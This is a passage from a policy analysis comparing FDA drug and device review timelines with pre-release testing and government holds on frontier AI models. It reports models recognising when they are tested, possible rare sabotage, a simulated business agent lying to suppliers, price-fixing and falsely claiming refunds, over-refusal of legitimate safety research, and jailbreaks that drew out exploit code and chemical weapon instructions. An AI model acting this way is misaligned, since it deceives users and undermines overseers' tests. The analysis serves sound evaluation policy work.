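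The targets count only the days when the application is with the FDA. If reviewers need more data, they send questions to the company and stop the clock until it answers. Suppose the FDA studies a 510(k) for 60 days, the company takes 70 days to reply, and the FDA needs another 28 days to decide. The FDA has used 88 days and met its 90-day target, but the company has waited 158 days. This is how the FDA could meet the target for about 99 percent of the 510(k)s in the table while the average applicant waited almost five months.

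The FDA and the industry also have shared goals for total review time, which includes the company's days. A draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 keeps the PMA goal at 285 days and lowers the 510(k) goal from 128 days to 112, according to MedTech Dive. Recent averages are well above both. The investment bank BTIG calculated that PMAs approved in the first half of 2026 took about 599 days on average, up from 402 in 2025 (MedTech Dive, 2026). There were only 23 approvals, and a few very slow cases raised the average. BTIG also groups devices by approval date, so an application from several years earlier can still affect the figure.

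An AI law would also have to settle which days count. If the authority could stop the clock, a decision promised in 30 days might take 60. If it could not, a developer might answer questions slowly in the hope that the authority would run out of time. The FDA partly avoids this problem in drug reviews because it can refuse an application as it stands and start a new clock when the company resubmits.

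### What happens near a deadline

Most device reviews last nearly as long as the target allows. The FDA took at least 178 days to decide about 60 percent of the PMAs in the table, and it missed the 180-day target for only one of the PMAs it had decided. For 510(k)s, the 40th percentile was 85 FDA days and the 80th was 90. Reviewers may need all of this time, or they may schedule their work around the deadline. Either way, if AI model reviews had a 30-day limit, many would probably take 28 to 30 days, even for models that raised few concerns.

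Reviewers who run short of time may also approve something they would have questioned if they had another month. Carpenter, one of the sceptics about copying drug approval for AI, tested this with two colleagues in a 2008 study of FDA decisions. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a new warning of severe side effects. FDA staff disputed the data. The researchers also could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so the drugs that took longest may have been the hardest to judge.

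The FDA, which depends on the fees, says that the fee system has shortened reviews without weakening its standards. The 2008 study is a reason to be careful about deadlines, but it doesn't show that slow reviews are safer in general. A fixed date may push staff to decide before they have resolved their doubts. An AI authority could reduce that risk by letting reviewers extend a review for a stated reason, though developers would then be less certain of the release date.

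### Trials before the review

A drug company gathers most of its evidence before it applies. It tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, then on people in clinical trials that usually take years. Compass Pathways, for example, has applied to sell a form of psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, for depression that other treatments have not helped. Its application is based on three trials with more than 1,000 participants in total, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. The FDA's 8 or 12 months of review are in addition to the time spent on this testing.

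During the review, FDA staff mostly check evidence that already exists. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School says in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* that they typically analyse the company's data from scratch so that the company's presentation does not sway them. They also examine how the company will manufacture the drug, inspect factories where necessary, and review the label, where doctors can read whom the drug is for and what risks it carries.

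For some products, the FDA also asks a panel of outside experts for advice. A panel raises the target time for a PMA review from 180 days to 320. Few devices now go to a panel. Three PMA applications from fiscal year 2024 did, and none from 2025.

Pre-release testing of an AI model resembles clinical trials more than the FDA's review of them. METR and SecureBio run new experiments on a model, whereas FDA reviewers mostly reanalyse experiments that the company has finished. An AI regulator that only checked a developer's test results would be doing roughly what the FDA does, while one that ran all the tests itself would be doing work that drug regulators leave to companies. Salvador's plan falls in between, since the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would repeat a sample of them.

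The comparison gives little reason to think that AI reviews must take as long as drug reviews, which have to cover factories and large sets of patient records that have no close equivalent in AI. But people who expect AI reviews to take only days may be leaving out the stage before the review. Drug reviewers can work to a deadline because the slow experiments are finished before the review begins. If an AI developer applies before anyone has done the slow experiments, the authority has to wait for them, review the model without them, or refuse the application.

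### Fees and staff

In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to apply for approval of a new drug with clinical data. For devices, the standard fee was about $579,000 for a PMA, $174,000 for a De Novo request and $26,000 for a 510(k), and small companies could pay less. Companies also pay annual fees. The law sets the total that device fees should raise, and the FDA calculates the individual rates from it. That total was $366 million for fiscal year 2026, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Federal Register (2025).

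Fees do not guarantee that the FDA has enough reviewers. By January 2026 its drug centre had lost nearly 20 percent of its staff to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations and had its fifth director in a year, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. A government spokesman later told The Scientist that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators.

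The FDA expected to meet at most eight of its ten drug review targets for fiscal year 2025, after meeting all ten for the year before. Staff losses may have contributed, but the totals alone can't establish that. An AI authority would also risk missing its deadlines if the law fixed them while its staffing depended on each year's politics.

### Faster routes before 2025

The FDA has several ways to bring a product to patients sooner, and they save time at different points.

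Accelerated approval mostly shortens the trials. The FDA approves a drug on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. If that trial finds no benefit, the drug can still stay approved for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on this basis in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the approval stayed in force until 2023.

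Rolling review lets a company submit finished parts of its application while it completes the rest. The FDA still reviews the same evidence but can start earlier. Compass Pathways had permission to submit its application this way.

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product if its likely benefits outweigh its known risks. Pfizer and BioNTech asked for authorisation of their Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later. The FDA decided quickly, but it had results from a trial with tens of thousands of people. In March 2020 it had authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some Covid-19 patients on much weaker evidence. It revoked that authorisation in June, after studies suggested that the drug did not help. Emergency authorisations are now rare for devices. The FDA issued nine in 2025, all related to Covid-19, according to a search by the consultancy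 Emergo by UL.

Since 1997 the FDA has also accredited outside organisations to carry out the first review of some 510(k)s, hoping to make the process quicker. Ball's private regulators for AI would go further, because they would supervise developers instead of preparing decisions for a public agency.

### National priority vouchers

In June 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, began the most ambitious of these experiments, the national priority voucher. A company with a voucher would get a decision in one or two months if its drug served a goal such as meeting an urgent medical need, lowering prices or moving manufacturing to the United States.

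The one or two months covered only part of the FDA's work. The FDA required the company to submit its draft label and the manufacturing part of its application at least 60 days before the rest. It then planned to spend two to three weeks checking the full application and 30 to 60 days reviewing it. The process would take about 104 to 141 days from the first documents to the decision. The FDA could extend the review if the trial results were ambiguous or the case was especially complex.

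The voucher programme sped up some approvals by at least eight months, Reuters reported in Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, la FDA américaine aurait mis en suspens le programme*. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA also rejected one voucher drug, a treatment for a rare disease that makes the skin painfully sensitive to light.

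These drugs haven't been on the market long enough for anyone to know whether the faster reviews missed anything, because rare side effects may appear only after many people have taken a drug for years. Critics have instead objected to the process. Kesselheim said it was not clear how the FDA had the resources to review a drug so quickly, or what corners it would cut. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

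Critics also objected to who made the decisions. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, career reviewers made their own recommendations, a council of senior officials discussed them, and the usual FDA centre decided. But people who spoke to the Associated Press said two senior officials had declined to sign voucher approvals, one of them after looking into whether she had the legal authority to do so. In June 2026 the acting head of the drug centre confirmed that a former acting head had interfered in the review of Tzield, a diabetes drug, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. Tzield's maker, Sanofi, had reportedly asked the FDA to take the voucher back.

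The choice of drugs raised similar doubts. Companies that had made pricing deals with the White House marketed 10 of the 22 voucher drugs, according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group. This overlap doesn't prove that companies got faster reviews in exchange for lower prices, though the White House repeatedly announced vouchers and price cuts together. On 18 April 2026, President Trump also ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the FDA announced three of them six days later.

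The FDA awarded no more vouchers after Makary left in May 2026, and six people told Reuters that it had quietly shelved the voucher programme. The FDA says the work continues. According to Psychiatric Times, the nine drugs still waiting, including the Compass treatment, whose maker had counted on the voucher, may go back to ordinary reviews of 10 to 12 months.

An AI authority with a fast lane would face the same temptation. A developer with a rival about to launch would pay a great deal for a review that ended three weeks sooner, so officials who could choose which developers got one would have a valuable favour to give. Published rules for entry and a deadline that was the same for everyone would limit this, but neither would help much if senior officials could override the reviewers.

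### What carries over to AI

A delay takes away a larger share of an AI developer's time at the front of its market than of a drug company's. A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and American law can restore up to five years of the time lost to trials and review. A new drug may have no close competitor for much of that period, so a 12-month review is expensive but bearable. A record-setting AI model has typically held first place for about seven weeks. An average 510(k) review takes almost three times that long, and even the fastest voucher schedule, counted from the first documents, takes about twice that long.

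This comparison overstates the loss in two ways. Developers keep earning money from a model after a rival overtakes it, and if every rival faces the same hold, each still gets a period in the lead. The loss is most serious when competitors are not covered by the law or get quicker reviews.

A long review of one version is also more useful if the product then stays the same for years. Drugs usually do, unlike AI models, and this is part of the reason a regulator can take a year to review a drug.

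Many AI tests are much quicker than clinical trials. A tester can run thousands of copies of a model at once, repeat an experiment exactly, and try dangerous requests without putting a patient at risk. A drug company has to wait ten years to learn what ten years of use does to people. The slower AI tests are mainly studies that need human participants, such as laboratory tests with beginners.

A regulator could also take more risk with a product that it can withdraw quickly. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the regulator could copy accelerated approval and allow an early release on condition that the developer finishes the slower tests afterwards. But a dispute over whether the developer must switch off its model could last for years, as the one over Makena did, unless the regulator can suspend the release first and hear the appeal later.

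Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. When the FDA approves a drug with serious side effects, the patients who bear the risk are usually the ones who may benefit, and a doctor can help them decide whether to take it. With AI, much of the risk falls on people who may never use the model, so an authority could not leave the choice to individual customers.

The FDA's practice of starting work before the final application is probably the easiest part to copy. Suppose a developer gives the authority an early checkpoint 60 days before the planned release. The developer and the authority spend the first two weeks agreeing on the tests, and the authority then runs the slowest ones. The final checkpoint arrives 14 days before the release date, and the authority repeats the tests most likely to give a different result. If it finds no serious fault, it does not hold the release.

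This works for drugs because the early documents describe the same molecule the company will sell. Further training could change an AI model's behaviour after the authority has tested an early checkpoint. The developer would have to either stop making large changes two weeks before the release date or accept that a late change might delay the release.

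## How long outside testers have had, and what they could find

Most outside testers are not known to have had even two weeks with any version of a model, let alone its final checkpoint. They usually have to run their own experiments in the time they get, so the length of access strongly affects what anyone outside the company can find.

### The documented windows

Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list. Claude Opus 4.6 researched it, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results but still advises readers to consult the original sources. The entry for Opus 4.5 matches Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), and the entry for Opus 4.6 matches Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The other entries rest on the list's quotations from developers and testers.

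| Model and release date | Tester | Documented time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Not specified |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not specified |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Not specified |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not specified |
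| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from 10 July | First checkpoint received four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Early checkpoint |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint received on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to draw out dangerous help | Not specified |
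| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Checkpoints received on 24 and 26 January |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

The table shows no steady decline in testing time. METR's windows grew from about one week to three during 2025 and then fell to two. Some testers had much longer in 2024. Google let outside groups use a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and OpenAI's outside testers seem to have had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release. But METR had less than a week with o1-preview that year.

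These cases may not be typical, because many models went through outside testing whose length nobody published. The published windows could be longer or shorter than usual, since developers have more reason to publish a generous window and testers have more reason to mention a short one. The documented windows also stop in April 2026. Outsiders tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but no testing window appears to have been published for it, GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models. The public therefore can't tell whether testers had more or less time during the busiest months for releases.

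### Access, work and time to respond

Testers with a week of access may spend less than a week testing. CAISI, for example, spent only two or three days on its attempts on Opus 4.5. UK AISI's figure for Opus 4.6 counts days of work, so the institute may have had access for longer. The conflicting figures for o3 may differ only in their units, because 15 working days make three weeks.

The table also doesn't show how many people worked on each test. Ten specialists can do more in three days than two can do in a week, at least on work they can divide.

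The developer also needs time between the end of testing and the release to respond to what testers find. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November. If its eight days ran without a break, they ended the following Thursday. Anthropic released the model the Monday after that, so it would have had one full working day to deal with anything found at the end. METR finished its work on o1-preview three days before the launch and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before. A developer can fix a fault found on the first day of testing, but if the fault is found on the last day, the developer will probably have to postpone the release or go ahead without a tested fix.

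### What an evaluation needs time for

Before testing starts, the tester has to connect the model to its tools and build situations that resemble real use. UK AISI placed the two Claude models in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. By November 2025, the institute had built a simulation of ordinary coding work that models struggled to distinguish from real work. Having this simulation ready is probably one reason the institute could examine Opus 4.6 in three days. It could also compare the new model with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

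Next, the tester has to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because it has poor tools and instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to make machine-learning code run faster. It achieved more than twice the speed-up with an experimental set of supporting software as with the standard set. A tester who had time to try only the standard set would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

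Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These testers can reuse public benchmarks and familiar prompts, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun any that failed for technical reasons.

Testers need to repeat tests because a model can respond differently to the same request. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 300 clean runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. After 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks would probably pass both tests, but it would misbehave about 100 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as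 in real use.

Extra runs need not take many more days, but people have to read the results, and reading is harder to speed up. In March 2026, a month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found 11 suspect answers in a test of web research by teams of agents. When it removed the leaked solutions and repeated those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A similar mistake in a test with few questions could change the conclusion.

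Shortening a study with human participants can change what it measures. Anthropic asked biology experts to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52 on average, while those using Opus 4.5 had four days and scored 0.61. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra day may explain some of the gap. The older model may also have been more helpful.

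If testers have only enough time for the first round of tests, they can't retest the model after a fix, even though a fix can create a new problem elsewhere.

### Twenty business days

Two documents from 2025 give testers about four weeks. The EU Code of Practice, as quoted by miclchen, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says that 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel" systems. The Code's quoted wording allows exceptions, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call its figure a requirement. AEF-1 also leaves room for a shorter test of a modest update.

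The best-documented case only just reaches this standard of 20 weekdays. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release. It delivered preliminary results on the 17th of those weekdays, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the launch. UK AISI spent 15 percent of the standard time on Opus 4.6. Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of government access, which would include at least 20 weekdays if the developer offered the full period.

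*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review of Anthropic's testing, argues that outside testers get only days and that this is not enough. That seems right for new kinds of test. It is less clear that every release needs 20 days, or that testers would find much more in 20 days than in 10. A fair test would be to plant several faults in a model, give equally good teams one, two or four weeks with it, and compare how many faults each team found.

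### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

The strongest documented evidence against short testing windows comes from Apollo Research, which tested Opus 4.6 for misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend). Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

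Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic, Apollo told readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

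Apollo showed independence by choosing not to publish preliminary results that would have sounded reassuring. But Anthropic did not need Apollo's verdict to release the model. Under pre-approval, an authority that depended on Apollo's evidence would have had to extend the review, refuse permission or approve the model without it.

A longer window might not have been enough, either. Apollo did not say how many days it needed, and nobody yet knows how to build tests that a capable model will never recognise. UK AISI's results for the same model show why this is hard. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but less likely to say it was in one. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5 and 50 percent for guessing. But it mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 percent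 of interactions, down from 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

UK AISI found no research sabotage, but warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would notice. More test runs would help detect only the rare sabotage.

Five days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk that relied partly on outside testing. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) quotes the report's claim that an assessment including external testing had found "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic also used its own simulations, studies of the model's internal workings and records of real use. But among the outside alignment tests in the system card, only UK AISI's three days of work clearly supported the claim. Apollo had declined to judge, and Andon Labs had found behaviour that worried it.

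### Faults found in a few days

Short tests have still revealed things a regulator would want to know. In its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI gave the model hundreds of cybersecurity challenges and had it help experts with real tasks. CAISI found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' software and planned to report them to its maintainers. This was useful evidence that the model could help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse, though it based that decision mainly on its own tests and on intelligence about attackers.

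Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 made more money than earlier models, but it also tried to fix prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and falsely told customers it had sent refunds. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profit. Anthropic responded by warning developers to be careful about giving the model a single narrow goal.

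In the clearest case of an outside finding that led to an improvement, the improvement did not come until the next model. UK AISI reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. Anthropic says that the released version of Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the checkpoint UK AISI had tested, but does not credit the institute with the change. In February, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 refused 26 percent of its safety research tasks, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.5. By then Anthropic had built its own test for this kind of refusal, which also showed a large improvement.

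There is much less public evidence of testers finding a fault that the developer then fixed before release. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. Secrecy may explain some of this, since details of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. An approval authority could publish the general type of each fault, the date it reported the fault and the date of the fix, without describing the method. This would give outsiders some way to judge whether its reviews made a difference.

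Testers can also miss faults because they use the wrong test. In a small trial before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave an automated tester access to a computer desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet, although such misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5, which customers had been using for about two months, showed a similar weakness in the same trial. Another week of text-only tests would probably not have exposed the problem.

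### Making a short final window sufficient

A tester can shorten the final testing period by starting the slowest work early. For its own studies with human participants, Anthropic uses an earlier version of the model with the safety training removed, then runs automated tests to check that the released version has comparable dangerous abilities.

Anthropic also tests several checkpoints for dangerous abilities and uses the highest score on each test. If an early checkpoint scored 62 on a biology test and 40 on a cybersecurity test, and the final one scored 58 and 47, Anthropic would base its assessment on 62 and 47. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model can do, and it is useful because different checkpoints did better in different fields. It works less well for safeguards and behaviour, which late training may change.

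Standing access would let a tester use a developer's newest models throughout the year. The tester could build its tools between releases and would already know the model family when a new version arrived. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) similarly treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life. CAISI's agreements allow testing before and after release, but do not necessarily provide continuous access.

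Standing access would also help testers check earlier findings, because they could return to versions the developer had replaced. The main drawbacks are the security risk of giving more people access to unreleased models and the need for staff to support the testers all year. Charnock and colleagues suggest that strict access controls and a dedicated contact at the company could reduce both problems.

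Automated testing saves the most time on work that would otherwise need people to hold thousands of conversations. Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations on Opus 4.6, in which another AI model questioned it and judged its answers. In a separate exercise, Anthropic ran about 50 rounds of 20 AI investigators each, around 1,000 investigations in total, and used the findings from each round to choose the next 20 questions. The investigators found, among other things, that the model sometimes answered requests about illegal drugs written in technical notation after refusing the same requests written in plain language.

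But somebody has to judge whether the automated tester is reliable. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that much of Anthropic's evidence is Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for its own tests under time pressure. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could use that opportunity to influence its results, but judged the risk low in this case. An authority could reduce the danger by using models from several developers, as Anthropic did in a smaller comparison where its own, Google's and OpenAI's models scored the same transcripts.

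Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity challenges, so the test can no longer show whether later models are more capable. An authority that relied on automated tests for quick final checks would have to keep writing harder ones between releases.

### When the tested version is not the released one

UK AISI tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic continued to change the model afterwards. The released version mentioned being in a test somewhat more often than that checkpoint did, and refused less. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage and expected the same tests to give the same result. That was probably reasonable, but it meant relying on the developer to assess changes that the outside tester had not seen.

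The arrangement for Opus 4.6 was better because UK AISI, which again did most of its work on an early checkpoint, later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and a large difference between them would suggest that the results might not apply to a third checkpoint.

Whether an outdated test result still applies depends on what has changed since. A model found to know a lot about viruses will usually still know it a week later, but filters that nobody could get past may have since been loosened to allow more legitimate requests. An outdated result can favour the developer, as in the case of the filters, or count against it, if the tester reports a fault that no longer exists.

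A longer window makes this problem worse unless the developer stops changing the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly over 20 business days. Freezing a model that is otherwise ready would delay its release by four weeks. Briefly retesting the final checkpoint would take much less time, but it would only detect changes in what the repeated tests measure.

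## Approval in practice in the United States and China

Outside testers have had time with a model because the developer agreed to it. In the United States and China, the government has also had a say in the release itself, though officially neither country's system is a licensing system. The US government kept new Anthropic and OpenAI models off the open market for part of the summer of 2026. Since August 2023, China has required many AI services to file with a regulator before they open to the public.

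### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer systems against attack. Section 3, on the release of AI models, gave agencies 60 days to build a test and a voluntary framework around it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cybersecurity abilities. Agencies use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The order does not mention help with biological weapons, or a model's tendency to act outside its limits, as grounds for covering a model. Keeping the benchmark secret helps prevent developers from training models to do badly on it, but it also means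 that a developer can't work out alone whether its next model will qualify.

The framework is meant to let developers ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It is also meant to let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with the government so that defenders of critical infrastructure get the model early.

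The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model. The public can wait longer, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. For example, if a developer gives officials a finished model on 1 March, gives partners access on 31 March and releases it to everyone two weeks later, the public gets the model 44 days after it was ready.

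The last clause of the section rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than Fenwick's reading, which is that the government may not make the framework compulsory. The clause limits only what officials can do under this section and does not affect their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

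### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The length of government access was in dispute before the order was signed. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

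Thirty days looks like a compromise between those positions, and nobody has published a technical reason for it. Fourteen days is only ten working days, half the period the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The draft's 90 days would have been longer than any gap between record-setting models in the year to September 2026, so a developer that waited the full period could have expected a rival to overtake its model before it went on sale.

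### The August framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders still could not answer.

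Most of what is known about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, which draws on people who attended White House briefings. They said covered models are closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either term. Various officials, rather than a single agency, take part in the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment where detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have limited access. The sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

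Two of these details affect how long a hold would be. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This addresses the risk of testing one checkpoint and releasing another, but it means less of the review can overlap with the developer's own work. It is unclear whether the limits on employees apply to the developer's staff. If they do, the developer could not easily keep testing and improving the model while officials examined it, and more of the 30 days would be added delay.

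The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and according to Axios it explicitly says that it does not restrict them after release. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for reviewing models in advance, which is strongest when a release can't be undone. One possible defence is that open models are usually less capable. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model from about six months earlier, and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A voluntary American framework would have had little influence on its developer anyway. But an American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as the closed ones, and under the framework as described, it would face no review.

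Secrecy also divides the industry. A large company that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around it, while a smaller competitor may not learn that its model is covered until late in development. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework. Foreign governments do not know whether they count as trusted partners. Nobody has established whether this is connected to the reports in September that UK AISI would lose access to new American models.

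### The order against Fable 5

Both of the documented holds began before the framework existed. They are evidence of what officials did without one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order restricting both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

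The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular product now needs an export licence. According to the National Law Review, nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes such rules. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat giving them a controlled technology as an export. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from this rule to spare American businesses. It is uncertain how well export law fits a model whose weights stay in the United States while customers abroad receive only its answers (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

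A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government has not published its own assessment, so only one side of the technical argument is public in any detail. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*).

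The government had already been given a chance to test these safeguards. Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Amazon's method was not universal either. If officials were right that it was dangerous, the testers either missed it or did not recognise how serious it was. If Anthropic was right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a false alarm. Pre-approval would not have removed this disagreement, because an authority that had approved Fable 5 on 9 June would have faced the same report three days later.

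The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score very low on added ability. A regulator would still have to decide what score justifies blocking a release, and might not want the companies it regulates to write the scale.

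The two sides settled after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Some users complained that the restored model was worse at routine work and refused basic questions in biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI. The order therefore changed the product, but it is less clear whether it made anyone safer, because CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

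In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.

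### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, according to The Information. The preview opened two days later.

In a post that day, Altman called the preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). If so, the company considered the model ready on 26 June and would not have chosen most or all of the delay before the public launch. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but accepted it as the quickest route to a wide release.

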